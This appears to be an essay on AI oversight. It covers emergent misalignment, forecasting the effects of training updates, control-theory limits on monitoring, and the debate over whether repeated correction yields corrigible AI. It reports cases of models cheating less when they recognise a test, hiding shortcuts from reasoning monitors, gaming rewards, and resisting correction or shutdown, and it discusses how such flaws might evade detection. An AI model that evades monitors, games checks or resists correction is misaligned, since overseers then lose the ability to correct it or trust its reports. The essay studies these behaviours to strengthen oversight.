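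At every 25th checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the researchers collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Training on risky financial advice made the model misaligned on these questions, with both a rank-1 adapter and a larger one.

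Rao and colleagues conclude that answer length accounted for most of the apparent rapid repair of a misaligned model. Initially, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even when it was trained on risky answers again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, renewed training on risky answers did corrupt the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Their reported results show the effect of length more clearly for the model's resistance to a second corruption than for the rapid repair. A developer who trusted the original result might have thought that brief training on good examples gave lasting protection.

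They also looked for the internal transition. At each step t, they compared the direction back to the adapter's position five steps earlier with the direction forward to its position five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the two is −1 if training moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and 1 if it reverses, so a sudden turn appears as a spike. They found a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment and didn't recur in later phases. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

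This is weaker evidence against a transition than it may seem, because the published comparison matches the spike from the rank-1 adapter with behaviour measured using the larger adapter, and all the training runs used a single base model. Still, the comparison shows that the spike isn't yet a reliable warning sign.

The cut-off at 30 could also make a gradual change look sudden, a risk that Arnold and colleagues saw in pass-or-fail scores. Suppose the answers' alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. As the average falls from 55 to 45, 35 and 25, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.6% to 7%, 31% and 69%.

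The main finding, that narrow training can cause broad misconduct, still holds, and Rao and colleagues reproduced it themselves. There is now much less support for the claims that the change happens at a sharp internal transition and that a few good examples repair it permanently. The sensitivity to answer length is a warning to developers, because it means a feature of the data that nobody was thinking about can determine whether a correction lasts.

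### Harmless-looking data

Training data can have side effects without containing anything obviously bad. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had increased dishonesty. That part of the training also covered robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic left it out of the next version.

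Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the model is markedly more honest when it works as an agent. But it earned less than Opus 4.7 in a simulated year of running a vending-machine business. It ended with $5,787 at one setting, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7, and with $2,992 at the maximum setting, compared with $10,937. It was also somewhat easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in material it read, although Anthropic's safeguards closed that gap in practice. Both declines are in areas the omitted training covered, so the repair may have had its own side effects. But much else changed between the two versions, and the results don't show which change caused the declines.

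To study such effects on a larger scale, Ye and colleagues built a program that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. One of its methods writes a description of a dataset, generates about 150 examples from it, and fine-tunes a small model on them. It then tests the model for an unwanted behaviour and revises the description. The search produced 6,575 datasets that increased one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many had similar effects on larger models and on models from other families.

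On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. The program had searched for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so these figures don't measure how common such effects are in ordinary training, but they show that people can't reliably catch them by reading the data.

### Predicting an update's effects

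Predicting whether an update will cause harm is harder than identifying an effect that is known to exist. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters could predict if training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, and by more than training on harmless data would. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including deception and sycophancy. They measured ranking accuracy, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models with a plain prompt scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to predict the effect on themselves scored 0.45.

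A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.80. It uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how strongly the data pushes towards the failure in question and how broadly towards misconduct in general. A simple statistical formula combines those ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the model being updated already is to it. The breadth rating contributed most of the predictive power, which fits the idea that narrow examples can strengthen a general bad character.

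The forecaster was right about 70% of the time on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, but only about 22% of cases in the original test set were harmful. If it is right 70% of the time on both kinds, then among 1,000 updates with that mix it would catch 154 of the 220 harmful ones and raise 234 false alarms. These forecasts are useful for deciding what to inspect, but not for approving a release. The test also measured failures by the model's choices on multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

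Forecasts can also get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), the paper's forecasting method predicted that the rate of an unintended behaviour would be 23.2% after training, but the actual rate was 63.4%. The method's advantage is that it is faster than training. For one model, it took about seven and a half minutes, while training took 42.

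A developer can test a new version of a model on real conversations before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new version write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, the new version is less likely to suspect a test and behave differently.

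The method was better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common than at predicting its exact rate. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 84% of cases. For GPT-5.4, its rate forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous release, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst miss was a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, particularly in the tools the model could use, so better engineering may reduce them.

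Replaying conversations might have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if OpenAI had checked the responses for it. OpenAI had already tried the new version with real users in an A/B test, so it needed a way to measure sycophancy more than it needed realistic prompts.

### Several small updates or one large one

Releasing one change at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem and gives the developer more chances to stop. In the example with three rewards, flattery would rise from 0.2% to 2.7%, then to 23%, and a developer measuring it would probably not release the third change. The GPT-4o update also consisted of small changes, but OpenAI tested them separately and released them together.

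Small steps are also harder to detect. Suppose each of ten updates raises the rate of some misbehaviour by a tenth, starting from 1%. The rate is 1.1% after the first update and 2.6% after the tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise with a standard statistical test, a developer would need about 163,000 replies from each version. Comparing the original with the tenth update would take only about 1,100 replies from each. As with repeated image edits, a developer who compares each version only with the one before can miss a large total change.

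Ordinary variation makes drift harder to detect. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it, although changes to standing instructions and other updates may explain some of that variation. Small updates are therefore safer only if the developer keeps an old version as a fixed reference, runs the old and new versions on the same prompts, and measures the behaviour that is drifting.

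## What the human overseer can see, and how soon

A developer can track a drifting behaviour only if some test measures it. Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its inputs can work out its state from its readings over time. For example, a car's speed is observable from its position, because two positions a second apart give the speed, but the number of passengers isn't, because a full car and an empty one can make the same journey.

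### What a reading leaves out

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, gives a simplified model of training that shows how much a reading can miss. The weights form a list w, each update u changes them with some random noise, and the developer reads a single score y, such as toxicity:

next w = w − u + noise

y = c·w + noise

The list c gives each weight's contribution to the score, so a change to the weights that leaves c·w the same doesn't change the score. With 1,000 weights, changes in 999 independent directions are hidden in this way. More readings of the same score don't reveal them, because in this model a change in a hidden direction never affects the visible one. Noise can therefore build up in the hidden directions while the score stays on target.

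Real models are far from linear, and developers score them on many tests, but the leading models have vastly more weights than anyone has tests, so some changes to the weights may not show up in the scores. Most of these hidden changes probably don't matter. An overseer can do without knowing every weight as long as the scores differ whenever the model's behaviour differs in a way that matters.

A reading can also measure the right quantity inaccurately, as when the user misjudged every letter's formality. If the target is 50 and the readout is always 2 units too low, even a model that follows every correction exactly ends at 52, because the readout then shows 50 and the user stops correcting. The integral term can cancel a steady disturbance, but it doesn't help here because it adds up measured errors, and the measured error is now zero. The user can discover the fault only with a second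 measurement that doesn't share it.

Tests can understate how often an AI model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A developer who saw only the 7% figure would have little reason to correct the model. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one environment.

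### When the correction changes the reading

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can search it for signs of a shortcut, such as code that passes its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was also accidentally applied to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

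During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who relied on how often those terms appeared would have concluded that the penalty was working.

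In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the frequency of these terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from only two runs.

The penalty changed both the behaviour and how it showed up in the reading, when it should have changed only the behaviour. This can make the behaviour itself worse. For example, suppose a model earns 1 point for a successful shortcut and loses 1.25 points if it mentions the shortcut. If it mentions 90% of its shortcuts, each one earns 1 − 0.9 × 1.25 = −0.125 points on average, so training discourages shortcuts. But training also discourages mentioning them. Once the model mentions only 60% of its shortcuts, each one earns 0.25 points on average, and training begins to encourage shortcuts.

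Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy gives up one way of correcting the model so that overseers can read reasoning that corrections haven't distorted. It doesn't guarantee that they can trust that reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

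### How well people detect errors

Even an accurate readout is useful only if someone notices what is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight into monitoring and intervening. They argue that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Motivation, time and clear responsibilities matter too. An organisation that makes someone responsible for an AI system without giving them the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

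Expertise is only of limited help when an error is hard to see. For example, when machine-learning researchers examined harmless-looking training data, they did only modestly better than guessing at identifying its side effects.

What an overseer sees also depends on how closely they look. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader at first seemed wrong, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that some numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code by enough to change what the solution did. A reviewer short of time will naturally start with the summary, which comes from the same model that did the work.

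To illustrate the effect of workload, suppose a reviewer has eight hours to examine 240 outputs, 12 of which contain an error. A careful check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a quick look takes two minutes and catches 40%. The reviewer may also have a program that flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones.

| How the reviewer uses the day | Caught among 240 outputs | Caught among 480 outputs |
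|---|---|---|
| Careful checks until time runs out | 2.2 of 12 | 2.2 of 24 |
| Quick looks | 4.8 of 12 | 4.8 of 24 |
| Careful checks of flagged outputs, then quick looks if time remains | 9.0 of 12 | 12.8 of 24 |

Being thorough works poorly unless the reviewer has some way to choose what to check. Doubling the AI system's output halves the share of errors that either of the first two methods catches, even if the reviewer is just as skilled and attentive. The flags help a great deal, but the reviewer then depends on the program and will miss most errors of a kind it never flags.

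Outside overseers also can't always publish the evidence they see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check that part of the reasoning. Seeing the redacted evidence wouldn't have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

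Some failures can't be seen in any single output. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can correct one report at a time, while developers watch for changes across many scans. Suppose the tool used to miss 2% of bleeds and now misses 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, the developers need about 480 scans that show bleeding. At ten such scans a day, collecting them takes 48 days, even if the developers learn immediately which bleeds the tool missed.

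### Correcting on an old reading

A correction based on an old reading responds to an error that may no longer exist. If every reading is one round old, the loop becomes

next error = current error − g × previous error

The table starts from an error of 8 that has been there long enough for the first reading to be right.

| Gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
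| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | 14 | 29 |

With a gain of 1, the first correction removes the whole error. But the next reading still shows 8, so the overseer corrects by 8 again and pushes the system to −8. The error then swings back and forth indefinitely, even though the model carries out each correction exactly. With current readings, a gain of 1 would remove the error in one round, and even a gain of 1.5 would converge.

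For a delay of d rounds, the loop converges only if the gain is above zero and below

2 × sin(π / (4d + 2))

where the angle is in radians. This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. An overseer with old readings can therefore make smaller corrections or wait for the readings to catch up before correcting again. Both make the loop slower. Waiting has the advantage that the overseer doesn't need to know the gain so precisely, provided that the system stays still in the meantime.

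This kind of delay hardly affects someone editing a letter with a chatbot, because they see each reply at once. It matters more to a company that learns about a problem from users after release, or to a regulator who receives a report months after the tests.

### Whether waiting periods help

AI capabilities keep improving while people evaluate a model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. If a model is the newest when a 90-day assessment begins, it will have a little over half the time horizon of the newest model when the assessment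 ends. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the newest model's horizon would be about three times as long as the assessed model's.

Companies also use each model to help build the next, so an undetected fault could affect the successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay for slower progress so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline also includes risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies, which could all improve what overseers see during the wait.

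Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

Critics argue that such waits are far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. In the forecast, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly less capable. Häggström (2026),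 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, so that 14-day waits would total 84 days.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits of the technology. A short wait has the same drawbacks to a lesser degree if competitors don't also wait.

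The forecast of 126 days is evidence against relying on the wait to gain a year or two for safety research. It is weaker evidence against the more limited aim of getting each model's test results before that model helps build its successor. Fourteen days may be enough to finish automated tests, but not to catch a rare failure that takes 48 days to show up, as in the brain scan example. Waiting also achieves little if overseers have nothing new to measure, or no power to act on what they find.

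### What control theory can offer an overseer

Engineers have built safe aircraft and power grids without perfect knowledge of them, and some researchers want AI oversight to follow their example. Perrier argues that tests give evidence of safety only under particular conditions, and that formal control theory could extend that evidence to a stated range of conditions. Perrier proposes dividing AI systems into ten layers, from hardware to society, and identifying what people can measure and change at each. This would help people work out whether a control at one layer interferes with a control at another.

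Amo Alonso and Pavone want controllers to act while a model runs because training can't anticipate every user and situation. They point out that engineers learned to control jet engines by sensing and correcting a few relevant quantities, even though they couldn't fully describe the engines. They accept that generative models differ from the machines classical control was designed for, since the models are enormous, strongly nonlinear, and change on several timescales at once.

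Other researchers use control theory mainly to find where oversight could fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing can fail because of bias or indicators that lag behind events, decisions can be too rigid, and interventions can come at the wrong time. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, even if the system is far less capable than a superintelligence.

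Their account also draws on an idea from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who argued that a controller needs enough variety in its responses to match the variety of disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, and then

number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

An overseer with three responses to 12 kinds of failure can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than four, at least three of them unwanted. Extra responses help only if the overseer can tell when to use them. If the readout shows only "safe" or "unsafe", an overseer following a fixed rule can use at most two responses, however many are available. Shutting the system down avoids the four-outcome minimum because it leads to the same outcome whatever the failure, but it also stops useful work.

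*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that looks for faults in the whole control structure, including its sensors and delays, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The method gives people who run AI systems a practical way to search for these faults. But the paper doesn't address alignment, and its analysis doesn't yet cover systems that modify their own training, the situation Amodei's speed limit is meant for.

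A sceptic can object that control theory works best with a usable model of the system, a fixed goal and trustworthy measurements, and that AI oversight often has none of them. Perrier addresses the lack of a usable model by modelling the uncertainty and aiming for a high probability of safety instead of certainty. That requirement is less strict, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities, and a bound based on a poor model may not hold for the real system. Chin and colleagues accept that goals can be vague and treat the ability to change them as part of control. This is more realistic than assuming a fixed goal, but it makes it harder to define what is guaranteed.

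The measurement problem is the hardest of these for formal methods to solve. A proof that a controller keeps a reading within limits covers the behaviour only if the reading still tracks it. In Google's training run, the penalty itself made the written reasoning less informative, whereas reducing the fuel to a jet engine doesn't make its temperature gauge less accurate. Overseers therefore need to keep some measurements out of training and use them to check the readings they train on.

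## The argument that repeated correction can make an AI system safe

Even overseers with good measurements need a system that lets them act on what they find. The forum reference page *Corrigibility* (2025) describes a weak and a strong form of this willingness to be corrected. A weakly corrigible system doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or fix mistakes they made in building it. A strongly corrigible one also helps, for example by rebuilding its shutdown button if something destroys it. Developers have to build in either form deliberately, because a system is less likely to achieve almost any goal if people change that goal or shut the system down.

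### A ravine instead of a balance beam

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, argued that developers don't have to get a system exactly right. An agent will generally prefer to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of its overseer's wishes, the distortion will persist or grow. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Many imperfect starting points then lead to the same place, which makes corrigibility a basin of attraction. Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam they could fall off.

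The argument concerns agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include staying informed and in control. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the shutdown button because the overseer wants it to at that moment. It doesn't need an accurate picture of human values to do this. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano points out that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is less safe, since a slight difference in values could make the agent and overseer adversaries.

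Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that training a system to satisfy short-term preferences will make it corrigible. In *0. CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal. Suppose developers train a system to be both ethical and corrigible, but its idea of ethics is slightly wrong. Its ethics then gives it a reason to hide the flaw, because people who saw the flaw would change its ethics. A system whose only goal is corrigibility has no such reason, but it will also serve a bad overseer. Harms thinks the wisest course is not to build superintelligence yet, and offers the proposal as the least dangerous target for companies that try anyway.

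For either version to make a system safe, five things have to be true:

1. A nearly corrigible system accepts correction or helps with it.
2. Its remaining flaws become visible while people can still fix them.
3. Each correction repairs the cause of a flaw and not only the symptom.
4. No step carries the system out of the basin.
5. The disposition survives greater ability and new conditions.

These premises depend on each other. Suppose a system's distance from full corrigibility is 10, and it stops cooperating if the distance passes 20. Each round of correction removes 30% of the distance, and training for new abilities adds 3. These effects balance, so the distance stays at 10. Any system that starts below 20 is in the basin and moves towards 10, which is close to full corrigibility but short of it. If flaws become harder to find and each round removes only 10%, the balance point moves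 to 30, outside the basin. A system that starts at 10 will then move away gradually and pass 20 in the seventh round.

### Whether a nearly corrigible system helps

Discussions of the corrigibility basin often merge the claim that a corrigible system stays corrigible, because it notices and corrects its own drift, with the claim that a partly corrigible system becomes more corrigible. The second claim is stronger, since it requires that systems close to full corrigibility don't settle into some other state.

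Whether people can correct a flaw depends on whether the system will let them. If a system follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can fix this by politely asking it to follow all instructions. But Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, imagines a system that does whatever its supervisor wants unless this would wipe out the frogs of the Amazon. It might obey every request in testing, yet it would resist an attempt to remove the exception, because removing it would make the frogs less safe.

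In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms suggested that a system that is 90% corrigible may help to fix the other 10%. Whether it does depends on what is in the 10%. We can't tell from how often the system obeys, because an exception that matters in only one request in a million still matters every time someone tries to remove it.

Harms also relies partly on developers to make a system more corrigible, and assumes that they understand corrigibility and want more of it. If they reward a system for pleasing them, one that is willing to be changed will help them move it in the wrong direction.

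Developers may be able to build agents that at least allow correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points from a task, but its overseers are about to update it, which will leave it with 6. An ordinary agent would give up 1 point to disable the update and keep 9. The transformed agent scores each option as if it could prevent updates without losing points, so doing the task scores 10, disabling the update scores 9, and it chooses to do the task and accept the update. It also considers only its current predictions, which removes the incentive to manoeuvre for better ones later. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the new goal through a prompt. This is evidence that an agent can accept correction and still do useful work,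 but an agent that allows updates won't necessarily point out its own flaws.

The ease of updating today's chatbots is much weaker evidence for this argument. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Harms distinguishes corrigible systems from ones that people can correct only because the systems are weak. GPT-5 doesn't stop people from changing its weights, but it couldn't stop them if it tried.

### Whether the flaws become visible in time

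Jeremy Gillen agrees with Harms that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that repeated testing and patching can reach it. Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builder soon fixes the leaks and the drag, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the lake can't reproduce those conditions. The builder therefore runs out of faults to fix long before the ship is safe. Most of the work is in understanding how the ocean differs from the lake, estimating the stresses and making each part strong enough.

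For AI, the equivalent of the storm comes when a system has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen suggests several flaws that might appear only then. After examining its own habits, the system might drop some that look good to its developers. Or it might defer to an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, and so stop deferring as it learns.

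Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and tests can reveal 80 of them. If each round of testing and repair removes half of the remaining detectable flaws, 2.5 of the 80 are left on average after five rounds. The developers see a 97% improvement, but the system still has the other 20 flaws, and further rounds won't remove them.

A corrigible system could report problems itself. Gillen replied that the system is in much the same position as its developers, since it too is guessing about conditions it hasn't met. One reader asked why the system couldn't notice a problem as it arises and report it while it still wants to. Gillen accepted that some changes would be gradual enough for this, such as a growing awareness of how little the overseer knows, but expected many others to be abrupt, because a system that examines a habit may reject it at once. Other readers pointed out that people often keep habits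 long after they stop endorsing them, and that loss of religious faith tends to come in stages. Gillen thought the religious comparison was decent but noted that doubts can also build up unacknowledged before a quick change. How much warning overseers would get therefore depends on how AI systems revise their motives, which nobody yet knows in any detail.

### The case for iterating anyway

Nearly all technology has advanced through building something, watching it fail and improving it, as Gillen acknowledges. Early engineers built steam engines and aircraft before they had a complete theory of steam or flight, and they learned from their failures what a theory had to explain. AI developers have no theory of minds to use instead of trial and error. When testing reveals a fault, a developer who learns why it arose can also look for others with the same cause.

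Partial detection lowers the risk too. Suppose each of the 100 flaws independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. With all 100, the risk of disaster is 99.4%. With only the 20 hidden flaws left, it is 64%, which is much lower but still far too high to accept. If better tools allow developers to find and fix half of those, it falls to 40%. Gillen agrees that each repair improves the odds, but objects that the benefit soon levels off, so a developer has to estimate how much risk will remain and decide whether to continue.

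Developers' accounts partly support the argument for repeated correction. Tests before release missed both GPT-4o's sycophancy and the dishonesty that Anthropic traced to one set of training data, but the companies found these faults while they could still repair them. Slow, staged deployment takes advantage of this by exposing a system to new conditions while it has little power to do harm. The slower pace that Amodei proposes would give developers more time to find faults at each stage.

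This argument is limited by how much harm a failed round could do. In the same interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Harms says that engineers can redesign an aeroplane after a crash, but nobody would be left to redesign a superintelligent system that killed everyone. Iteration is well suited to faults that first appear in a small and reversible form. The record so far consists of such faults, so it can't show how many faults would first appear in a large or irreversible form.

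Gillen thinks repeated correction will almost certainly fail to make AI safe. He bases this estimate on imagining how a mind might work and listing flaws that every test would miss but that would matter later. Gillen admits that this method could exaggerate the danger, and that gaps in knowledge about future systems make the estimate harder. The exercise gives good reason to expect some hidden flaws, but much less reason to be nearly certain that they will be fatal.

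Iteration could also succeed indirectly. In Gillen's one hopeful scenario, developers, or the AI systems working with them, realise that they can't find and fix flaws well enough. They then push for a pause and for research into systems whose beliefs and desires people can read.

### Whether a repair reaches the cause

The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour from a language model is to train against examples of it. Gillen points out that the behaviour will go away whether the training has removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. The second outcome is worse than leaving the behaviour alone, because the developer loses the evidence of the problem. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, for example, the model mentioned its shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them.

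Further tests help only if they can distinguish repairs that fix the cause of a problem from superficial ones that only hide the symptom. Suppose half of all repairs are of each kind. If later tests catch nine in ten of the superficial repairs, only 9% of the repairs that pass are superficial. If the tests catch one in ten, the figure is 47%, so passing is almost no evidence that a repair fixed the cause. Tests catch fewer superficial repairs when the system knows it is being tested.

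Access to a model's reasoning or internal workings should help, because it can show a developer why a behaviour occurred. Gillen expects less from written reasoning than many developers do. A flaw that appears only under new conditions may not show in the reasoning beforehand. Language models can also plan some way ahead before they write, so a more able model might consider what a thought would reveal before writing it down. A repair could still reach the cause, but these limits mean that a developer needs evidence of how the repair worked as well as evidence that the behaviour stopped.

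### Whether a step can leave the basin

Byrnes's main objection is that a system can change in a very large number of ways. Corrigibility is a basin only if a system that drifts in any direction is pulled back. A model with a million weights can drift in a million independent directions, and the claim has to hold for all of them and every combination. One change might distort the system's idea of what people want, and another might weaken its ability to monitor itself.

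Suppose each direction has a one-in-a-million chance of lacking the pull, independently of the others. The chance that all million directions are safe is about 37%. But critics of Byrnes's argument replied that learning doesn't push a system equally in every direction, and that likely updates fall within a much smaller set of directions. If that set contains 1,000 directions, the chance that all of them are safe is 99.9%. The directions also may not be independent. For example, if the system understands and rejects anything that would make it less corrigible, that could protect it in every direction at once.

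The reply defeats the argument from numbers alone, but it leaves open whether such a reason exists. Byrnes notes that training can reliably improve anything that is measured, but that nobody can measure corrigibility, because a deceptive system may behave exactly like a corrigible one. The protection therefore has to come from the system monitoring itself, and drift can damage that monitoring too.

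Byrnes tells a story of how this might happen. A corrigible system learns that its supervisor cares deeply about a friend. Because it adopts most of the supervisor's attitudes, it begins to care about the friend too. It then resolves to obey the supervisor except in the unlikely event that the supervisor turns against the friend. The system never held a false belief or meant to become less obedient, but it now has an exception that it will protect. The story is invented, as Byrnes says, and a capable system might foresee the problem, but the story describes how a system could leave the basin through small steps alone.

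Narrow training can lead to broad misconduct, which is called emergent misalignment. This shows that a modest update can have unintended effects, but not that a system trying to stay corrigible would fail to notice them.

Large changes to a system are a separate danger. Harms has since added a warning to *0. CAST* about flaws in the proposal, including the basin metaphor. The metaphor places systems close together if they are similarly corrigible, but developers change a system by altering its weights or design. A small change to the weights can make a large difference to corrigibility, and a small gain in corrigibility may require a completely different design. If systems of the current type could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, they would seem to be near the bottom of the basin, yet the last step would mean building an almost entirely new mind. Careful developers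 might land in the basin again, but the pull that protected the old system would not help them during the jump. A reviewer of Harms's work replied that the advantage is real and important, but weaker and less reliable than the metaphor suggests.

### Whether corrigibility survives greater ability

Christiano expects AI systems to get better at staying corrigible as they become more capable. He argues that an agent that can work out how to deceive its overseer should find it comparatively easy to predict that the overseer would object, and that more capable agents should make fewer mistakes in predicting this. If near-term systems predict people's wishes well enough to be corrigible, their successors should too.

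This addresses the worry that a powerful system might misunderstand its overseer, but not the worry that it might understand perfectly well and stop caring. Christiano accepts that a learned disposition can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that corrigibility learned in this way doesn't by itself protect against such failures.

Harms describes a pressure that might push the other way. As a system learns to be effective, it is likely to learn to protect itself from interference, because interference usually hinders its work. Even a corrigible robot should shield its circuits from an electrical surge, for example. The system then has to learn not to resist its overseer's interventions, even though resisting interference is useful almost everywhere else. Harms doesn't know whether this pressure is stronger than the pull of the basin.

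One proposal is to test and correct the system continually as it grows more capable, so that it encounters new conditions gradually. Gillen objects that a system with above-human research ability may realise that it would prefer not to be corrigible, and by then it might be able to hide this. Slow progress gives overseers more chances to test the system, but it doesn't make the test results more reliable.

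In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds current systems more reassuring. He allows that their good behaviour may come from a mix of strange, inhuman drives. But if such mixes already produce behaviour that carries over safely to new situations, similar ones in more powerful systems may do the same. This is evidence against the view that only a perfectly understood motive can be safe. It is weaker evidence about situations in which a system could successfully resist its overseers, since current systems have hardly ever been in one.

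### Whether the overseer's wishes are safe

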